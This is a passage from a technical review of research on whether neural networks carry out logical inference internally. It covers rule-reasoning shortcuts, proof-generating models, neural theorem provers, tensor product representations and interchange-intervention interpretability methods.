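The rule scores 100% on provable queries and 0% on unprovable ones, which is close to what the Neural Unifier did. The two effects nearly cancel out in the full dataset, so a check of all the data would show almost no bias. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, found that 51.2% of the depth-0 statements containing "not" were true.

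The unification unit's training data was much less balanced. Only 11.4% of its depth-2 queries were unprovable, so a network could get most of the labels right with the rule, and few examples would contradict it. Language models may also lean this way from the start. When Li and colleagues prompted a RoBERTa model that had not been trained on the puzzles, it labelled 64.6% of the "not" statements false. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found a similar shortcut in a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where every example with the words "nobody is" had the label "contradiction".

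The bare rule can't fully explain the Neural Unifier's results, because half of the synthetic puzzles contain negation. In those puzzles, Clark and colleagues negated about a fifth of the statements in facts and rules. If about a fifth of the provable conclusions are also negative, the rule would get roughly 80% of provable queries right in these puzzles and 90% over the whole test set, well below the Neural Unifier's 98%.

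A slightly better shortcut would close most of the gap. The network could find a fact or a rule's conclusion about the same property as the query and check whether the two match in containing or lacking "not", without proving the rule's conditions. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does backward chaining by prompting a language model and writes each new query as text. It makes this comparison in a separate step, only after proving the rule's conditions. If the Neural Unifier makes the comparison without the proof, it will be right whenever a proof exists but usually wrong otherwise.

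Results on reworded puzzles suggest the same thing. Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers rephrase facts and rules, so that "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". A RuleTaker trained on the synthetic puzzles at all depths scored 66.6% on the reworded ones. On provable queries, the depth-2 Neural Unifier scored between 99.6% and 100% at every depth, while Picco and colleagues' own RuleTaker mostly scored near 10%. But the fact-checking unit by itself got only 71% of the depth-0 queries right on this data, so it would be surprising if the Unifier's perfect answers at depth 4 came from real lookups.

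The reworded puzzles come from puzzles without any negation, where the "not" rule predicts exactly 100% and 0%. The overall accuracy of a network that follows it should therefore equal the share of provable queries:

| Depth, reworded puzzles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable queries (%) | 32.5 | 40.1 | 66.9 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 92.4 |
| Neural Unifier, overall accuracy (%) | 32.6 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.3 |

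Some results fit less well. On hand-written puzzles about electrical circuits, the depth-2 Neural Unifier answered 78% to 83% of provable queries correctly at depths 1 to 3, so whatever it learned did not transfer perfectly to new vocabulary. The depth-1 version answered 96.4% of provable queries correctly at depth 1 but under 40% at every other depth. A rule based on "not" alone would work about equally well at all depths, so it can't explain the depth-1 version's results, although some of those figures are unreliable.

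### Experiments that would settle the matter

The easiest test is to split the errors by whether the query contains "not" and whether the puzzle does. Picco and colleagues released their code, and training both units takes less than five hours on a single graphics processor. If the depth-2 version labels "Bob is kind" true and "Bob is not kind" false across many puzzles, it would be hard to dispute that it uses the shortcut.

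This would still not show what q₀ contains. One could compare it with the input embeddings of the correct reduced query, "Bob is rough", and of alternatives that differ by one word, such as "Bob is smart" and "Bob is green". The alternatives need to be this close because the unit might copy "Bob" and "is" from the original query, which would make q₀ look similar to any sentence about Bob. One could also decode q₀ directly by finding the word in BERT's vocabulary whose input embedding is nearest to each vector. If the vector at the position of "green" regularly decoded to "rough", and the correct substitutions also appeared for people and properties not used in training, that would be strong evidence for the hoped-for reading.

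Failure would be less conclusive, since q₀ might hold the same information in a form that doesn't resemble word embeddings. A probe could be used to test q₀ for that information, with the unit's input as a control because the puzzle already contains "Bob is rough".

The wiring also allows a direct test of whether the fact-checking unit uses q₀ as a query. An experimenter would compute q₀ from the intact puzzle, then delete "Bob is rough" only from the context that goes to the fact-checking unit. If q₀ works as the query "Bob is rough", the unit will no longer find the fact and should answer "false". If q₀ is only a signal for "true", the answer should stay the same. Deleting other facts one at a time would serve as a control and would show whether q₀ points to "Alan is blue" instead.

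A simpler version, the deletion test that Clark and colleagues used, removes the fact from the whole puzzle before either unit processes it. The depth-2 Neural Unifier would probably still answer "true", because deleting the fact makes a provable query unprovable, and the published figures show that the network gets nearly all unprovable queries wrong.

No published follow-up appears to have run any of these experiments, so the question from 2021 is, strictly speaking, still open. But the accuracy figures make it unlikely that q₀ generally stands for a reduced query in the depth-2 version. Later work on small networks found that transformers can learn to chain backwards, but good accuracy on deep provable queries was weak evidence that the Neural Unifier had learned to do so.

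### Networks that output the proof

Before the Neural Unifier appeared, researchers had trained networks to produce proofs for the same puzzles. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) adds two classifiers to the RuleTaker design. One averages RoBERTa's output vectors over each fact or rule and predicts whether that sentence belongs in the proof. The other takes the vectors tᵢ and tⱼ of two sentences and their difference tⱼ − tᵢ, and predicts whether a link runs from the first to the second. An optimisation step then picks the most probable set of links that forms a connected graph.

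These classifiers are much like probes, except that Saha and colleagues trained them jointly with the network on known proofs. PRover produced exactly the right proof for 87.1% of queries. At depth 5, 99.3% of its answers were correct, but only 65.1% of its proofs were, although on average it found six of the seven links. Answers can be right when proofs are wrong because a separate classifier gives the answer and does not depend on the proof. PRover's proofs also leave out the intermediate conclusions, so they would list the rule that makes Bob rough without stating that he is rough.

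In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained T5, a transformer that generates text, to write proofs that include these conclusions. This raised the share of exact proofs at depth 5 to 86.4%. They tried two methods. One writes the answer and the entire proof at once. The other derives a single conclusion, adds it to the puzzle as a new sentence, and repeats until nothing new follows, then checks whether the query or its opposite is among the results. The two methods differed most on proofs deeper than any in training. Both models below were trained on depths up to 3.

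| ProofWriter, accuracy in % | Answers, depth 5 | Proofs, depth 5 | Answers, unprovable queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 72.9 | 27.4 | 99.6 |
| One conclusion at a time | 98.9 | 87.8 | 99.7 |

A proof that a network writes in one go may be a rationalisation. Tafjord and colleagues checked such proofs by putting each step to the same network as a separate question. For depth-5 queries, only 13.8% of the proofs were both correct and confirmed by this check. If the network instead generates one conclusion at a time, it adds "Bob is rough" to the text from which it then derives "Bob is green", so the finished proof consists of steps the network actually took. The computation between one sentence and the next is still hidden in the network's vectors, but it covers only one rule.

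The step-by-step method is reliable, but it derives everything that follows from a puzzle, relevant or not, and the growing text can exceed the 512 tokens that T5 accepts by default. PRover and ProofWriter also need correct proofs as training data, whereas the Neural Unifier learned from true and false labels alone.

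## Provers that compute with vectors but keep the steps explicit

A conventional program can also produce readable steps, without a network trained on correct proofs, by carrying out the proof itself and using vectors only to compare symbols. The program keeps track of which rule and facts it is using, so nobody has to search the vectors for the steps.

*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) describes systems of this kind, called neural theorem provers. They fill gaps in knowledge bases, which are collections of facts such as fatherOf(Abe, Homer). Here "fatherOf" is a predicate, the name of a relation, and Abe and Homer are constants.

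### A proof about a grandfather

Rocktäschel and Riedel's own example has two facts and a rule, where X, Y and Z are variables:

1. fatherOf(Abe, Homer)
2. parentOf(Homer, Bart)
3. grandfatherOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)

Suppose that the query is grandpaOf(Abe, Bart). Ordinary backward chaining fails immediately, since "grandpaOf" appears in no fact or rule. A neural theorem prover has a learned vector for every predicate and constant, and scores the match between two symbols a and b by how close their vectors are:

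k(a, b) = exp(−‖v_a − v_b‖)

Identical symbols score 1, and symbols whose vectors are far apart score close to 0. If the vectors for "grandpaOf" and "grandfatherOf" are 0.1 apart, the query matches the rule's conclusion with a score of exp(−0.1), or 0.90. The prover records that X is Abe and Y is Bart, using names rather than vectors. The first condition is now fatherOf(Abe, Z), which matches fact 1 with a score of 1 and makes Z Homer. The second is parentOf(Homer, Bart), which is fact 2 and also scores 1. A proof's score is the score of its weakest match, so this one scores min(0.90, 1, 1) = 0.90.

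The prover tries every other route too, because any two vectors have some similarity. For example, it could match the query directly to fact 1. If the vectors for "grandpaOf" and "fatherOf" are 0.5 apart, and those for Bart and Homer are 1.2 apart, this bad proof scores min(0.61, 1, 0.30) = 0.30. The prover's answer is the highest score among all proofs up to a chosen depth, and the proof with that score shows the steps.

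### Turning a rule vector back into a name

Neural theorem provers can also learn rules. The researcher supplies a template such as "r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y)", in which r, s and t are vectors without names. During training, the prover hides a known fact and tries to prove it from everything else. The training adjusts the vectors so that such proofs score high while proofs of made-up facts score low. To read the finished rule, one replaces each vector with the nearest known predicate:

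| Rule vector | Nearest predicate | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | grandfatherOf | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| s | fatherOf | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| t | parentOf | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With these invented distances, the template becomes the grandfather rule. The rule's confidence is 0.82, the lowest of the three similarities. Rocktäschel and Riedel point out that no proof using the rule can score higher.

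The prover still computes with the vector, though, not the name. Suppose s is 0.20 from "fatherOf" and 0.21 from "motherOf". The decoded rule covers only fathers, but if Mona is Homer's mother, the prover will conclude with a score of 0.81 that she is Bart's grandfather. Also listing the second-nearest predicate would expose the problem.

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the method on facts about 244 countries, where the prover had to infer a country's region. It could use the country's subregion in the easiest task, but had to use its neighbours in the next and sometimes the neighbours of those neighbours in the hardest. The plain prover learned slowly because only the highest-scoring proof affects training, so they also trained a version that shares its vectors with ComplEx, a network that scores facts directly, without a chain of steps. The scores below measure how well each system ranks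 true statements above false ones, with 100 as the maximum.

| Evidence available | ComplEx | Plain prover | Prover trained with ComplEx | Confidence of the decoded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subregion | 99.4 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 0.90 |
| Neighbours | 88.0 | 87.4 | 93.0 | 0.63 |
| Neighbours of neighbours | 48.4 | 56.7 | 77.3 | 0.32 |

The prover's learned rules decode to the ones a person would write for each task. But decoding always returns some predicate's name, even when none fits well. The last rule's confidence of 0.32 means that at least one of its vectors is 1.14 away from the predicate whose name it was given.

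### Greedy provers and their odd explanations

A conventional prover abandons a branch as soon as two symbols differ. Neural theorem provers can almost never do this, so they compare each goal with every fact and rule, and the work grows very quickly as proofs get longer. In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2020) noticed that most of these comparisons are unnecessary because only the best proof counts. The fact that best matches a goal is the one with the nearest vector, which standard search software can find quickly. They chose rules in a similar way, expanding only those whose conclusions lie close to the goal, though this heuristic can miss the best proof.

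The resulting greedy provers could handle FB122, a knowledge base with 91,638 facts about 9,738 people, places and other entities. On test facts that follow from known logical rules, the greedy prover had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, compared with 0.887 for ComplEx. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the system's ranking. On the remaining test facts, the prover scored 0.313, slightly below ComplEx's 0.329. The prover did better only on facts that follow from rules, as one would expect if its advantage comes from using rules.

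Minervini and colleagues also found that an error in the evaluation code had inflated some of the 2017 results. After correction, the plain prover's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.60 to 0.35 on a set of kinship relations and from 0.88 to 0.80 on a medical one. The scores on the countries data did not change.

Some of the decoded rules look wrong. For the task with neighbouring countries, one rule is that X is a neighbour of Y if X is a neighbour of Z and Z is located in Y. By this rule, France is a neighbour of Europe because it borders Spain. The rule needed for the task has the same conditions, but its conclusion is that X is *located in* Y. The greedy prover still scored over 90 on this task, so perhaps the vector for the conclusion was close enough to "located in" to be useful, or other rules compensated for the error.

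A proof can also reach a true conclusion through a false rule. On WordNet, a database of word meanings, the greedy prover found two proofs that Congo is part of Africa. The higher-scoring proof (0.995) uses the fact that Africa has Congo as a part. The other (0.787) relies on a rule that a thing is part of whatever it is an instance of. WordNet lists Congo as an instance of "African country", and the prover accepted "African country" as a match for "Africa". The same rule would make Everest part of "mountain peak". Both proofs are readable, and a person can quickly reject the second, but the score alone is little indication that its rule is false.

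*AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses a neural theorem prover to check plans that a language model writes, and describes the result as "a provable guarantee" that a plan is valid according to the system's learned model of the world. But a high score from a standard neural theorem prover guarantees only that the vectors in the proof lie close together.

*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) takes a different approach to scale, and its design comes closest to what the Neural Unifier was supposed to do. A small trained function takes the vector of the goal's predicate and produces vectors for the predicates of the subgoals. The positions of the variables are fixed, so each output vector has a known place in the subgoal, and a reader can look up its nearest predicate as before.

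### DeepLogic

Cingillioglu and Russo (2019), in *DeepLogic*, trained networks without a prover to guide them. They gave the networks small logic programs as raw characters, along with a query, and trained them only on whether the query was true. One part of the network reads a statement such as p(a) character by character and turns it into a vector of 64 numbers. Another part keeps a state vector, which starts as the query's vector. In each iteration, the network weights each rule by comparing its conclusion with the state, computes an updated state for each rule, and combines these states using the weights.

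The weights show which rules the network uses, and by default they followed the order of backward chaining. When Cingillioglu and Russo reversed the order in which the network reads the parts of a rule and left out one type of puzzle, a version of the network learned forward chaining instead. The weights don't show the intermediate conclusion, which exists only in the state vector, and Cingillioglu and Russo did not decode that vector.

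They looked instead at the vectors for single statements, using principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. Plotted along the first, second and last of these directions, the statements form a lattice. The first two directions separate the predicates and the last separates the constants, so that roughly:

v(p(a)) − v(p(b)) ≈ v(q(a)) − v(q(b))

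Ideally, a vector for "Bob is rough" would have this kind of structure. The evidence for the lattice is a picture of three directions out of 64, including the one with the least variation. Cingillioglu and Russo did not compare the lattice with vectors from an untrained network, which might also be similar for strings that share a letter. They also did not swap the part for "a" with the part for "b" to see whether the answer changed.

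Another of their plots shows that a vector can easily contain irrelevant information. They gave the network names made of the letter p repeated up to 64 times, although names in training had at most two letters. As the names got longer, their vectors converged to two points, one for odd lengths and one for even lengths. Anyone could train a probe to tell odd lengths from even ones, but no puzzle depends on the difference. Cingillioglu and Russo suggest that the network learned parity, but reading the same letter repeatedly may simply make the network alternate between two states.

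The best version answered 98% of one-step problems correctly, 95% of two-step problems and 94% of three-step problems. The training problems needed at most three steps. In tests with up to 32 steps, accuracy fell steadily beyond three, even though the network got an extra iteration for each extra step. Cingillioglu and Russo suspect that each iteration adds noise to the state. A neural theorem prover's record that X is Abe doesn't get noisier with each step.

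All their networks failed on one type of puzzle, with accuracies of 50% to 52%, when guessing would give 50%. In these puzzles, f(X, Y) holds if q(X, Z) and d(Z, Y) do, the same form as the grandfather rule. The network has to find a Z that satisfies both conditions, while the neural theorem prover records that Z is Homer.

Variables are awkward to represent by position alone. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes training vectors so that statements that unify are close together and those that don't are far apart. But p(X) unifies with both p(a) and p(b), which do not unify with each other. If unifying statements are never more than d apart, then p(a) and p(b) can be at most 2d apart, which limits how well distance can separate statements that unify from those that don't.

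### Rewriting formulas as vectors

Neural theorem provers keep each intermediate statement in symbols. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Lee, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could skip the symbols and derive one vector from another for several steps. They used HOL Light, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can rewrite formulas. For example, it can use the theorem x² = x · x to rewrite 3² = z as 3 · 3 = z. It cannot use x + y = y + x to rewrite 3² = z, because the formula contains no plus sign.

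In the final version of the work, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained one network to encode a formula T as a vector γ(T) of 1,024 numbers, and another to encode the theorem P as π(P). From these two vectors, further layers predict whether the rewrite will succeed and, through a function e, what the vector of the new formula will be. The researchers can then feed each predicted vector back in:

l₁ = γ(T₁), l₂ = e(l₁, π(P₁)), l₃ = e(l₂, π(P₂)), and so on

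HOL Light applies the same rewrites to the actual formulas, which provides a reference trace. The network receives only the first formula and the theorems.

Lee and colleagues trained the network on single rewrites of existing theorems. Of the 115 million pairs of formula and theorem, 1.6 million were successes. At first the network made its predictions accurate by giving nearly all formulas the same vector, which destroyed the information that later steps need. Lee and colleagues prevented this by not letting the prediction error adjust the vector that serves as the target. They also added a little noise to the formula vectors, which helped more as the number of steps grew. The 2019 version avoided the same problem by fixing one set of vectors in advance, but it needed a third network to translate between two vector spaces.

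To test a predicted vector, Lee and colleagues used it to predict which theorems could rewrite the formula next, and compared the predictions with the rewrites HOL Light could perform. One baseline used the vector of a randomly chosen formula instead. The other ignored the formula and ranked theorems by how often they rewrite any formula, which works better than chance because a few theorems apply almost everywhere.

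The 2019 version lost a significant part of its accuracy over four steps but remained much better than the random baseline. The 2020 version remained much better than the baseline over nine steps and lost less accuracy. Some of the decline occurred because the network had trained only on original theorems. Its predictions got worse with each rewrite even when it encoded the correct rewritten formula directly, so that errors could not accumulate in the vectors.

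These baselines do not test whether the original formula's vector, left unchanged, would also predict fairly well what can happen several steps later, as it might if a rewrite changes only a small part of the formula. Lee and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they examined rewrites that become possible or impossible after a step. The network correctly recognised rewrites that had become possible, which a copy of the old vector could not explain, but it often missed that a rewrite was no longer possible. For instance, once 3² = z has become 3 · 3 = z, the rule x² = x · x no longer applies, but a network with this weakness may still predict that it does. Lee and colleagues suspect that errors in their training labels are responsible, since they treated randomly chosen theorems as failures without checking them.

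The predicted vectors therefore carry some information about the new formula. Lee and colleagues never translated a vector back into symbols, so their work doesn't establish whether the vectors contain the formula itself. We know which theorem the network applied at each step only because the experimenters chose it.

### A network with labelled units

*Neural Structural Reasoner* (Jia, Pan and Ji, 2026) describes a network whose internal activity is readable because its units are named in advance. The network has one unit for each entity, one for each relation and its inverse, and one for each entity-relation pair. Connections between the units for these pairs store the facts. Other units represent chains of relations, and the network learns which chains tend to lead to the same entity as a single relation.

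When asked where Brazil has an embassy, the network first activates the unit for "embassy". Learned connections then activate the unit for another relation, about voting in the United Nations. This unit and the one for Brazil together activate the unit that pairs the voting relation with the UK, and then the unit for the UK, which is the answer. Jia and colleagues write that "the activation trajectory is the computation", which is fair for this design. The steps can be read without a probe, and there is little doubt that the network uses them.

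An explicit step can still be invalid. Voting patterns don't establish that a country has an embassy anywhere. The network has learned that the two relations often occur together in its data, and its trace shows this. Another of its rules uses a chain of book exports and economic aid to conclude, with a confidence of 0.93, that an embassy exists.

The network's accuracy is competitive on some datasets and clearly lower on others. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.81 on facts about nations, where the best system reached 0.86, and 0.65 on kinship, where the best reached 0.79. On FB15k-237, a larger knowledge base, it scored 0.36 while the best system scored 0.51, but it trained in 0.6 hours instead of 10.4. These training times are for a faster version that finds the chains of relations before training by counting them in the data.

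### The price of a fixed vocabulary

In all the systems with readable steps, someone has to decide beforehand what a step can be about. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have to specify their network's entities and relations in advance. Neural theorem provers also need templates for the rules they learn. Even a useful intermediate conclusion can't appear in the proof under its own name if no predicate exists for it.

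Ordinary language does not come in this form. Minervini and colleagues let their prover use sentences by treating the words between two names as a new predicate, whose vector is the average of the word vectors. This helped when they replaced some of the facts about countries with sentences. But an average ignores word order, so "X is located in Y" and "Y is located in X" get the same vector. The crowdworkers' rewordings of the puzzles about Bob would be even harder to handle. Latent reasoners that learn to translate their vectors into text don't need a fixed list of predicates, but their translations may be wrong.

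A formal vocabulary can also be too weak. The neural theorem provers of 2017 cannot build expressions such as 3 · 3 out of smaller ones, so they cannot handle the HOL Light formulas. Lee and colleagues could encode any of those formulas, but nobody can directly read the intermediate vectors their method produces. Size is another limit, since a Neural Structural Reasoner for a knowledge base as large as FB122, which has 122 relations, could need up to 2.4 million units just for entity-relation pairs. Jia and colleagues expect that larger graphs and longer chains will require approximations.

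*Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (2026) combines exact steps with predicted vectors in Lean, another program for checking proofs. An existing language model proposes proof steps, and Lean's trusted core carries out and checks each one. A separate network learns to predict the vector of the next proof state, much as Lee and colleagues' did, but the search uses its scores only to decide which checked branches to explore first. A bad prediction can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but it can't introduce an invalid step.

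## Fitting symbolic structures to learned vectors

Neural theorem provers have readable steps because their designers supplied the predicates and constants. Nobody supplies symbols to an ordinary network, but its vectors might still be equivalent to a symbolic structure. One way to test this is to write a formula that turns a structure into a vector, replace the network's vectors with the formula's, and see whether the network still works. Another is to write an algorithm and check whether swapping part of a vector changes the network's output in the same way that changing a variable changes the algorithm's output. These methods have produced strong evidence about how networks represent their inputs, but much less about steps of inference.

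### Tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in 1987. They treat a structure as a set of fillers, each with a role. In a two-item list, the items are the fillers, and "first" and "second" are the roles. Every filler f and every role r has a vector of its own, and the list is a sum of products:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂

The symbol ⊗ means that one multiplies each entry of f by each entry of r, which gives a small table of numbers. Suppose that A = (2, 1), B = (1, 3), "first" = (1, 0) and "second" = (1, 1). With semicolons between the rows, the two orders of the list are:

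[A, B]: (2 0; 1 0) + (1 1; 3 3) = (3 1; 4 3)

[B, A]: (1 0; 3 0) + (2 2; 1 1) = (3 2; 4 1)

Simply adding A and B would give (3, 4) in either order.

Taking the dot product of each row with an unbinding vector recovers an item. The unbinding vector is chosen so that its dot product is 1 with the wanted role's vector and 0 with the other's. For "first" it is (1, −1). Applied to [A, B], this gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is A. For "second" it is (0, 1), which gives (1, 3), or B. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that unbinding vectors exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

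A network's vector need not look like these tables, because the fitted formula also includes a constant offset and a learned linear transformation W, which can stretch and rotate the result. But if "Bob is rough" has Bob in the role of person and "rough" in the role of property, the formula still predicts that replacing "rough" with "smart" changes the vector by W[(smart − rough) ⊗ property]. Bob doesn't appear in this expression, so the predicted change is the same for "Dave is rough", as it should be if the vector has the structure of the statement.

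### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, tested recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and have since largely given way to transformers. In each network, an encoder compressed up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder had to reproduce the digits from it. The researchers fitted filler and role vectors to bring the formula as close as possible to the encoder's output. They then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the formula's vectors, without further training.

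How well the formula fitted depended on both the roles and the network. For networks that read from left to right, the decoder reproduced 87% of sequences with roles that count from the left, 11% with roles that count from the right, and over 99% with roles that combine both counts. For networks that combined the digits in a tree, only roles that describe positions in the tree fitted. No set of roles worked well for networks that read in both directions, which were also worse at the task (83% correct).

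The method was less informative about four networks that encode ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues checked how often a classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vector as for the network's original vector. For judging sentiment and similarity of meaning, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other scheme. For SPINN, one of the four networks, agreement was 74% with a single shared role and at most 76% with any other scheme. Structure mattered more for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where tree roles raised SPINN's agreement from 58% to 76%. A single shared role ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "all rough people are green" from "all green people are rough".

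These fits required researchers to guess the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, instead trained a second network to assign roles from a set of 50. They applied it to a recurrent network that turns commands into actions, such as "jump left after walk twice" into walk, walk, turn left, jump. With the learned roles, the decoder produced the right actions for 94.8% of commands, compared with at most 44% with hand-designed roles.

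The learned roles were initially just numbers, but the researchers worked out what many of them meant. One role occurs only in commands that contain "after", and two others mark the last words of the parts before and after it. Rules based on these patterns correctly predicted every role in 98.7% of new commands.

Soulos and colleagues also used the roles to edit vectors. For "jump opposite left", the correct actions are two left turns and a jump. They subtracted the product for "opposite" and its role, then added the product for "around" and the same role. The decoder then produced alternating left turns and jumps, the correct output for "jump around left". Even several such edits in a row usually had the predicted effect, so the decoder does use these parts of the vector. These parts represent the words of the command, though, and the formula doesn't describe the decoder, which turns "walk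 twice" into two actions.

### The same formula in language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the method to large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* and found that the formula fits vectors in seven of them. They studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b most closely, using arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The roles were specific to the task, such as the subject of the second premise, and each token's vector could also represent the tokens before it. When the researchers replaced the vectors for the variable part of each prompt with the formula's vectors in every layer, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

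Editing the vectors also worked. Changing 3 to 8 in the vectors for −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

To answer the original problem, the model presumably computes the intermediate result 3 × −4 = −12. The formula has no filler for −12. Each of its terms depends on the identity of only one token, so it can't naturally represent the product of two numbers, short of tricks such as adding logarithms. The model still answered nearly as well with the formula's vectors, so it can probably do the multiplication later, at the positions where it writes the answer, whose vectors the researchers did not replace. This experiment can't show whether the model normally multiplies earlier.

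The syllogisms raise the same issue. The model had to pick the first valid conclusion of the four listed in the prompt, and it was right 76% of the time. The fillers were words from the premises and the candidate conclusions. A good fit therefore shows how the model stores these sentences, but not how it finds the valid conclusion. McCoy and colleagues leave for future work how networks build this structure and how later parts process it.

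They also fitted the formula without certain combinations of filler and role, then tested it on those combinations. If the model gave every combination an arbitrary code, the formula's accuracy on the new combinations would be no better than chance. Its accuracy was clearly above chance on every task except arithmetic, the one task with an obvious intermediate value, so the evidence for separate, reusable parts is weakest there.

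A fitted formula can also be easier to decode than the vectors it approximates. In another experiment, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's vector for the full stop at the end. The decoder got 71% of sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's approximations of them. The researchers take this to mean that the model's vectors have the symbolic structure only approximately. The result also means that an easily readable approximation may overstate how clearly the network itself represents something.

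### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Causal abstraction can test for intermediate conclusions more directly, because the researcher proposes an algorithm that contains them. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but sets one of its variables to the value it has for another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the part of the network paired with that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The swap in the network is a form of activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the result of every swap, including those that should leave the answer unchanged.

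Much of the early work used natural logic, which judges whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their words. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because taxis are cars. Negation reverses the direction, so "the people are not playing sitars" does not entail "the people are not playing instruments". A simple algorithm for such pairs needs two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation.

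If the taxi sentences are the base and the sitar sentences are the source, swapping the word relation should leave the answer at "entails", since sitars are instruments just as taxis are cars. Swapping the negation variable should change the answer to "neutral". Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) reported in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* that a version of BERT behaved like the algorithm on subsets of such sentences. The model first had to be trained on examples of this type, because models trained only on general data failed on examples with negation.

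Geiger and others then tested models on harder sentences with quantifiers, such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread". BERT got about 90% of these right, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that it only partially represented the relations between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". A simpler network showed no sign of the algorithm's structure.

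### Variables spread over many neurons

These early tests paired each variable with particular neurons, so they could miss a variable that was spread over several. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Recast for the rule that young and round people are kind, it works as follows. Let x₁ be 1 if Bob is young and x₂ be 1 if he is round, and 0 otherwise:

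h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive score means "kind", and the network is right in all four cases. In the base input, Bob is round but not young, so h is (−0.34, 0.94). In the source input, he is both, so h is (0.60, 1.28). If the algorithm takes "young" from the source, its answer becomes "kind". But replacing the network's h₁ with the source value gives a score of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so its answer is still "not kind". Replacing only h₂ also leaves the answer as "not kind".

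The network has rotated its input by 20 degrees, so rotating h back gives x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Swapping x₁ and then rotating by 20 degrees again changes h to (0.60, 1.28) and the score to 0.08, so the answer becomes "kind".

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

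Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Whether the first pair matches is therefore an intermediate conclusion. Sutter and colleagues later adopted the same task. Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on BERT, again with the natural-logic sentences. The first two rows below give the best interchange intervention accuracy with and without a rotation. The figures without a rotation use the alignment with individual neurons that was closest to the learned one.

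| | Small network, comparing pairs | BERT, word relation and negation |
|---|---|---|
| With learned rotation | 100% | 100% |
| Without rotation | 73% | 51% |
| Variable split into its inputs | 51% | 98% |

The last row shows that the two perfect scores mean different things. Suppose that BERT's vector stores "taxi" and "car" side by side, and the network has not yet compared them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the network will respond as if its conclusion had been swapped. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the coordinates of the supposed variable to look for the identities of the inputs. In BERT they could swap the identity of a word with up to 98% accuracy. The coordinates that had seemed to store the conclusion that "taxi" entails "car" stored the two words, which later layers could still compare.

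In the small network, the same search did no better than guessing. The vector apparently holds the result of the comparison but not the objects compared, and the network uses that result to reach its answer. The reported accuracies were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they may be too high. The method also found some agreement in networks with random weights, but only when their layers were far larger than the input. One of the trained networks with a perfect score had just 16 neurons in a layer, so layer size probably doesn't explain its result.

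This is good evidence that a vector holds an intermediate conclusion, though the inference is simple. The network always makes two comparisons and combines them in the same way. In a puzzle about Bob, by contrast, the rules are different each time, and the network has to find the ones that apply.

### Alignment search on current models

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits the 2023 extension of alignment search with making interchange interventions practical for large language models. But *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy measures only the algorithm's output, not its variables or how they depend on each other. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps can therefore get the same score if they predict the same answers after the swaps. Using a rotation, which is much more restricted than the nonlinear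 maps that can fit any algorithm, doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines another problem, which is that swaps can produce vectors unlike any that the network forms by itself.

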